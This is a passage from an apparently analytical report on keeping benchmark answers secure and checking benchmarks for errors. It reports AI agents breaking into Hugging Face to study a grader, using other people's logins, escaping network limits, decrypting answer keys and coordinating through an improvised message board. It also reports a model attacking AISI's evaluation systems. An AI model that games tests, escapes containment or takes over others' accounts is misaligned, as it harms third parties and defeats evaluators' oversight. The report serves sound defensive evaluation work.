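| Shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
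| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the system they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Of the 100 agents, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or transcripts, so at least 86 showed interest in both. The classifier picked the grader as the main reason for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

These figures are rough because the investigators didn't check the classifications in detail and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, for the analysis. They also found it hard to separate the two main motives, because an agent could want a transcript to learn about the grader. The 89 is therefore an upper limit on the number of agents classified as wanting solutions.

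The agents were still trying to cheat, and some did want solutions. But they mostly knew how to calculate the answers already, so "stealing the answer key" describes the break-in poorly. They seem to have gained little from it. Their interest in Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, partly because many runs had ended and partly because they had found nothing that would help them fool the grader.

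### Whether secrecy or poor containment was the cause

One reading of the incident is that withholding the answers led OpenAI's agents to break in for something they could otherwise have looked up. Claude could reach BrowseComp's answers with a web search and a few lines of code, whereas OpenAI's agents encountered gates and private files, and attacked Hugging Face, which hosted them. Hugging Face now jokingly makes this argument in the file that tells security researchers how to contact it, where it informs AI agents that CyberGym is publicly available on GitHub, so there is "no need to hack us".

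The access restrictions seem to have influenced what the agents attacked. The agents went to Hugging Face because they guessed it might hold material about their test, and started looking for logins when they found a dataset they couldn't open. If the GLM-5 transcripts had been public, the agents could have read them as soon as they had internet access, and some might have stopped there.

But publishing the solutions wouldn't have let the agents simply look everything up. OpenAI had meant to cut them off from the internet, so they would have had to escape the test environment to read even published ones. Some tasks also had no solutions to publish, and the solutions wouldn't have shown the agents how OpenAI was grading its test.

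OpenAI's agents had also behaved similarly when nobody was hiding an answer key. OpenAI describes two kinds of training task from May that depended on files the agents couldn't reach. One involved documents linked from a spreadsheet exercise, and the other a protein database file. Agents tried to get around the network restrictions or asked other agents for the missing file. One agent searched Hugging Face for it, using a login token that someone had left exposed online.

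Poor containment may instead have caused the break-in, and OpenAI's own timeline largely supports this reading. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were communicating with each other and probing the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It made some repairs and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

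Outside commentators draw similar conclusions. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating any system that runs code and monitoring logins and other credentials. Dubach argues that a network rule can enforce a boundary that a prompt can only tell a model to stay inside. These measures don't depend on what the benchmark's creators published.

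Anthropic has had containment failures too. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that a configuration mistake had connected to the internet. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, so such incidents appear to be rare among its models. The search doesn't show how common they are among OpenAI's agents, which had unusually persistent training and reduced safeguards.

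Failed containment explains more of what happened than the secrecy of the solutions does. Publication still matters, because benchmark creators decide what an escaped agent can find and where it will look. Although they can't repair a developer's network, they can keep private solutions off platforms that agents are likely to search.

The case also shows that secrecy about grading can give agents a reason to study the grader. If OpenAI had told the agents that it checked only the flag, most would have had no such reason, and the break-in might never have happened. But they could then have submitted calculated flags for any task, and the scores would have been worthless. It is better to generate the flags from a random secret value, so that agents can't calculate them, and to review the transcripts for shortcuts.

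### How much each protection can withstand

The table rates how well each protection works against crawlers, ordinary searches and a determined agent. The ratings are judgments based on the two incidents and the evidence on gates, copies and canary strings.

| Protection | Crawlers | Ordinary searches by an agent | An agent determined to find the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Good, if developers filter for it | None | None |
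| Encryption with a published password | Good | Good, until someone posts a readable copy | Weak: Claude got through in 2 of 18 attempts |
| Gated download | Good | Good, until someone posts an open copy | Moderate: logins stopped six of Claude's attempts, but OpenAI's agents used other people's accounts |
| Private files on a hosting platform | Good | Good | Moderate: an agent has to break in, and OpenAI's agents did |
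| Offline storage | Good | Good | Strong, unless agents can work out the answers another way |

Gated access also depends on the people who approve requests. Wijk and colleagues found that a few agents applied for access to private datasets and got it, while others never heard back. Another agent had access to a stranger's email account and considered emailing a dataset's owner for permission. It first consulted the other agents, and one vetoed the idea as social engineering, so it never sent the email. A creator who approves requests by hand should at least confirm who is asking.

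The low success rate against encryption is less reassuring when agents can share what they find. Each of Claude's two successes exposed the whole answer key, but every other run had to start from scratch. Suppose instead that 20 agents try to get the key, that each has a one in nine chance, as Claude did, and that any success helps them all:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (8/9)^20 = 91%

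The attempts wouldn't be fully independent, since the same obstacle could stop all of them. But once one agent had found a way past it, the others could use the same route. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents did this, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. Testers who keep their agents apart also protect the benchmark, because each agent then has to find the answers for itself.

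### What offline storage would change

With offline storage, the answer key is never on a computer that an agent can reach. After the agent's run ends, someone copies its responses to a disconnected computer that holds the key and the grader, and reports the score.

If BrowseComp's creators had not published the answers, Claude would have found no official answer file to decrypt. It would have had to keep searching, give up, or look for answers leaked elsewhere. The owners of the private CyberGym files would also have lost nothing if they had kept the files offline.

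Storing the answers offline might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents didn't know what they would find there, and many had only a vague hope of finding something useful. Offline storage protects the answers better than it protects the company, because an agent can attack a company on the suspicion that it has them.

It also wouldn't have kept ExploitGym's flags secret, because agents calculated them without a stored copy. In such tests, the flag has to be inside the system under attack because the agent's task is to retrieve it from there. The tester can't keep it offline, but can create a new random flag for every run and discard it afterwards.

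Transcripts need the same protection as the answer key. The GLM-5 transcripts first led OpenAI's agents to look for logins. If a creator stores the solutions offline but leaves the transcripts in a gated dataset, the transcripts may still contain a copy of the solutions.

An easier option is to encrypt the solutions properly and keep only the password offline. The encrypted file can then stay on Hugging Face or anywhere else, since an agent that copies it can't read it. First Proof's mathematicians did something similar with their proofs. While a benchmark is in regular use, its creators would decrypt the solutions only on the grading computer, after each run, and they could publish the password when they retire the tasks.

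Both versions have the usual drawbacks of a private answer key, and somebody has to move files between computers each time. The ARC Prize Foundation accepts a similar burden for its offline competition, but a small research group may not have the staff to do this for every team that wants a score.

For convenience, some evaluators are moving more of their work on private benchmarks online. Rogge (2026), in *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, describes testing six open models on a private Google benchmark, Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, entirely on Hugging Face's infrastructure, including the agents' environments and transcripts. Evaluators no longer need to keep a powerful computer running all day, but more of a private benchmark's material ends up on the platform where OpenAI's agents thought to look. Evaluators could reduce the risk by grading elsewhere after each run and moving the transcripts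 offline.

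## Whether a benchmark can be checked when its answers are secret

Keeping an answer key offline protects it from agents, but it also prevents outsiders from finding wrong answers in it. Wrong answers are common. Since 2025, reviewers have found faults in more than a quarter of the tasks in several leading benchmarks, some with public answers and some with private ones.

### Errors in public answers

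In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, tested an agent on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and noticed that some official answers looked wrong. It then used human experts and AI analysis to review the text-only questions in those subjects. Published research contradicted the official answer for about 29% of these questions (±3.7 percentage points). According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

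The exam's creators responded by checking a similar set of questions and revising their paper. They estimated the error rate at 18%, or 25% under a stricter rule closer to FutureHouse's. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions. Readers who doubt either estimate can look up the disputed answers, because both groups used an answer key that outsiders can obtain.

FutureHouse blamed the incentives that the creators had set. They wanted questions that leading models got wrong, and a question with a wrong answer key passes that filter easily. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong answers, and models solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. The filter keeps the other 190 sound questions. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model would have to make the same mistake to match the key:

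faulty share before the filter = 50 / 1,000 = 5%

faulty share after the filter = 50 / (50 + 190) = 21%

The share grows as models improve, so a benchmark that keeps only the questions models fail needs especially careful checking.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of faulty tests. It had audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all ones that o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. These make up 16% of the benchmark, but the full share of faulty tasks may be higher because the audit left out the other 362.

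Most of the faults were tests that rejected correct work. One task is to improve a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the instructions never mention, so an agent that fixes the problem but gives its function another name fails. A reviewer who saw only the instructions could not discover this fault.

This audit is weaker evidence for publishing solutions than FutureHouse's, because OpenAI would have had the tests and solutions even if they had been kept secret. It had selected the 500 tasks in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates. Although the tests and solutions were public, OpenAI's count came 18 months after the release.

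Public solutions can even hide a faulty task, because a model can use the official fix to pass an unfair test, which makes the task look sound. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the instructions didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it got the setting from memory of the software's release notes.

OpenAI had no such inside role in SWE-bench Pro. In its July 2026 audit, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task, comparing the instructions with the tests and the official solution before reading the automated analysis. They judged 249 broken. In a separate OpenAI review, AI agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which put the count at 200. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers'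 most common complaint was that the tests were too weak, so incomplete work could pass. An outsider with only the instructions would have missed these weak tests.

### Errors found in private answers

Creators can also find mistakes by rechecking their solutions when a model's answers differ. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 physics problems from specialists who hadn't published the solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several of them wrong. When the team consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in every case the corrected answer matched Astra's. Its final score with web access was 49 out of 50.

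The team did this without showing the answers to outsiders, but the method finds an error only if the model disagrees with the expert. If both make the same mistake, the wrong answer stays in the key. The experts may also have known the model's answers when they rechecked their work, which could have swayed them. The model also has to be accurate enough for its disagreements to be worth an expert's time. GLM 5.3, an open model, solved only 21 of the 50 problems, so it would have disagreed with many correct answers.

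Chandra and colleagues also kept problems that AI could solve, so they avoided the filter that concentrates wrong answers.

FrontierMath shows how long errors can last in a private benchmark. When Epoch AI released it in November 2024, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% and used 10% as a cautious figure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* then announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after people had checked the flags, Epoch released a second version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of an original 350:

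(135 + 12) / 350 = 42%

Scores rose for all models, but the ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The errors therefore mattered little for finding out which model was best, but they were more misleading about how close AI was to mastering the problems. In October 2025, Epoch had guessed that existing models could solve less than 70% of the main set even with many attempts. It attributed 10% to errors and concluded that the remaining 20% was probably too hard. Since over 40% of the problems turned out to have errors, many in that 20% were probably faulty rather than hard.

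Outsiders might have found the errors sooner if Epoch had published the answers, but that isn't certain. FutureHouse published its findings on Humanity's Last Exam six months after the benchmark came out. OpenAI took 18 months to report its findings on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch took 19 months for FrontierMath. By 2026, AI models had also become good enough to help look for mistakes, which may have mattered as much as whether the answers were public.

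A benchmark is much harder to check without the answer key. CritPt consists of 70 research-level physics challenges with secret answers, and its scoring service returns only a total score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported a score of 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists solve 56 of the challenges. Graded against the physicists' answers, the same model scored 82.6% on the original questions.

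The 14 challenges they left out can't explain this. Even if every official success was on one of the other 56, the gap would still be large:

highest possible official score on the 56 = (32.3% × 70) / 56 = 40.4%

smallest possible gap = 82.6 − 40.4 = 42.2 points

CritPt's answers or grader could be wrong, or the two tests could have given the model different tools. The physicists could also have made mistakes, perhaps the same ones as the model, since they were free to use AI. Ansari and colleagues think most of the gap comes from differences in evaluation. Only CritPt's creators can test this, by comparing the two sets of answers.

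The physicists could still judge the questions, and found flaws in 21 of the 56. One doesn't specify which of two common conventions to use when calculating the energy of a magnetic system, and the choice changes the answer by a factor of four. Anthropic had separately obtained expert corrections to 31 of CritPt's questions, so two outside groups did much of the same work.

The table shows the minimum share of each benchmark, or of the subject reviewed, in which reviewers found a fault. The definitions of a fault differ, so small differences between the rates mean little.

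| Benchmark | Answers | Reviewer | Share with a known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | Available to outsiders | FutureHouse | About 29% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | Available to outsiders | Ansari and colleagues | 43% (86 of 202) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | OpenAI | 16% (82 of 500) |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | Public | OpenAI | About 30% |
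| FrontierMath | Mostly private | Epoch AI | 42% (147 of 350) |
| CritPt | Private | Ansari and colleagues | 30% (21 of 70) |

Private benchmarks don't obviously have higher error rates than public ones. The main drawback of secrecy is that readers depend on the creators to look for and report errors.

### Audits by trusted outsiders

Creators can reduce this dependence by showing the answer key to an outside auditor or by publishing a sample of the solutions. PHYBench has 500 physics problems, but its creators published solutions for only 100. Ansari and colleagues asked for the rest and didn't get them.

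The public sample of 100 problems was enough to reveal a bad grader. The grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the same value was written as √6P/18 in the answer key. GPT-5.6 Sol had up to five attempts at each problem and failed every attempt on 56 of them. The reviewers blamed the grader for 40 of these failures, a faulty question or answer for 13, and the model for only 3. If the creators use the same grader for the other 400 problems, it probably rejects many correct answers there too.

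An auditor should choose tasks at random, rather than check only those a model fails. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues reviewed the 98 questions out of 202 that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed repeatedly. They removed 86 as faulty, and the model's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The model didn't get more questions right:

before: 95.5 correct on average out of 202 = 47.3%

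after: 91.2 correct on average out of 116 = 78.7%

Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but the team didn't look for faults among the 104 questions that the model had passed. The team's results on another benchmark suggest that many of these may also be faulty. Specialists reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, and found flaws in 30. The model had originally scored 61%, or about 30 questions. Only 20 questions were sound, so it must have received credit for at least 10 flawed ones, which an audit of its failures alone would have missed.

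A random audit can be small if it only has to detect a serious problem. With faults in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, a random sample of 20 would contain about 8 faulty ones on average, and would contain two or fewer only about once in 500 samples. An audit of this size would have cast doubt on Epoch's original estimate of 7%.

That assumes the auditor recognises every fault, which is difficult in specialised subjects. When two physicists reviewed the same failed answer for Ansari and colleagues, they agreed only 71% of the time on whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was to blame. A third reviewer settled the disagreements.

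The auditor also needs to be independent. OpenAI tests its own models on the coding benchmarks it audited, and Epoch reviewed its own work. Rivals can recheck an audit of public answers, but with private ones readers have to trust whoever saw the key. It would help if the auditor chose the sample and had the right to publish whatever error rate it found. If the creators had already published a hash of the key, the auditor could also confirm that the key it saw was the one used for scoring.

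### Tasks that nobody can solve

Benchmark creators can prove that a task is possible by applying a reference solution in a clean copy of the test environment, under the same limits that agents face, and then running the grader. They can do this privately and publish only the result, and an auditor can repeat the check.

But such a test doesn't show that the task is fair. The official solution to the "get_annotation" task passes because programmers wrote the tests to go with it, so creators should also ask someone who hasn't seen the solution to attempt the task.

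Many of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have no known solution to run, though the Linux kernel tasks based on published attacks do. Wang and colleagues know each flaw is real because they have an input that triggers it, but some flaws can only make a program crash.

*Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate 60% to 70% of its tasks are solvable in the standard set-up, which turns off common defences. About 270 to 360 tasks would then be impossible, and probably more with the defences on. Claude Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all the tasks, but 25% to 29% of the solvable ones. Nobody knows exactly which failures were on impossible tasks. The creators could count a task as possible once any agent has solved it honestly, and report a separate score for those tasks.

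Impossible tasks may also encourage agents to hunt for answers. Many of the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in were working on impossible tasks. AISI describes a similar but smaller case, in which it had made a cybersecurity task impossible by misconfiguring the test. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

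The two incidents suggest a link between impossible tasks and looking for answers, but they are too few to measure it. The models that AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat on its other tasks too, and OpenAI's agents had further reasons to look for answers, such as their mistaken beliefs about the grader. A tester could measure the effect of impossibility by giving the same agents possible and impossible versions of each task and comparing how often they look for answers.

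While the answers are secret, testers could let agents report that a task is impossible, though agents may give up too easily. GPT-6 Astra, working without web access, wrongly rejected two problems in *TheoPhysEval* as impossible.

### Who has seen the answers

Even if all the answers are correct, outsiders may suspect that one developer has seen them. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, when Epoch put the scores of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini below 2% (Fortune, 2025). That score became much harder to trust after people learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the solutions.

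Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role publicly, but it could have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch acknowledged that it should have communicated with the mathematicians better.

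Critics worried that OpenAI could benefit from FrontierMath's problems without training on them, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model. In a reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems.

OpenAI's staff denied having trained on the benchmark's problems or used them to guide o3's development. Developers also have a reason to keep a test uncontaminated, since they need to know how good their models are. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed o3's score was accurate but wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test on a held-out set. Epoch had approached several other funders before the deal with OpenAI, so the benchmark might have been smaller or later without that deal.

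Epoch's remedy was to withhold the solutions to 50 problems and give OpenAI only the questions, but it was still finalising this set when the dispute broke out. If a model's true score is 25%, the gap between its scores on these 50 problems and on the other 250 has a standard error of 6.7 points. The comparison would therefore reveal a fall from 25% to 2%, but it couldn't reliably detect a 5-point advantage from seeing the solutions.

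Epoch could also check whether older models' responses matched errors in the original answer key that it has since corrected. A model that works out its own answers should rarely give the same wrong answer as the key, so frequent matches would be strong evidence that a developer had used the key.

Epoch now discloses OpenAI's funding on the benchmark's main page and has published 12 problems with the logs of its tests on them. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. This access hasn't guaranteed OpenAI first place, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led on both the main set and the hardest problems in June 2026, but it may have helped o3 in 2024.

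Developers can also have unequal access to a benchmark that has no answer key. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found this on Chatbot Arena, where one company privately tested 27 variants. Testing unreleased models is a normal part of development, and it can be fair if every developer has the same opportunity. But a company can choose to publish only its best result, which chance may have inflated. Readers could correct for this if the company published the number of variants and all their scores.
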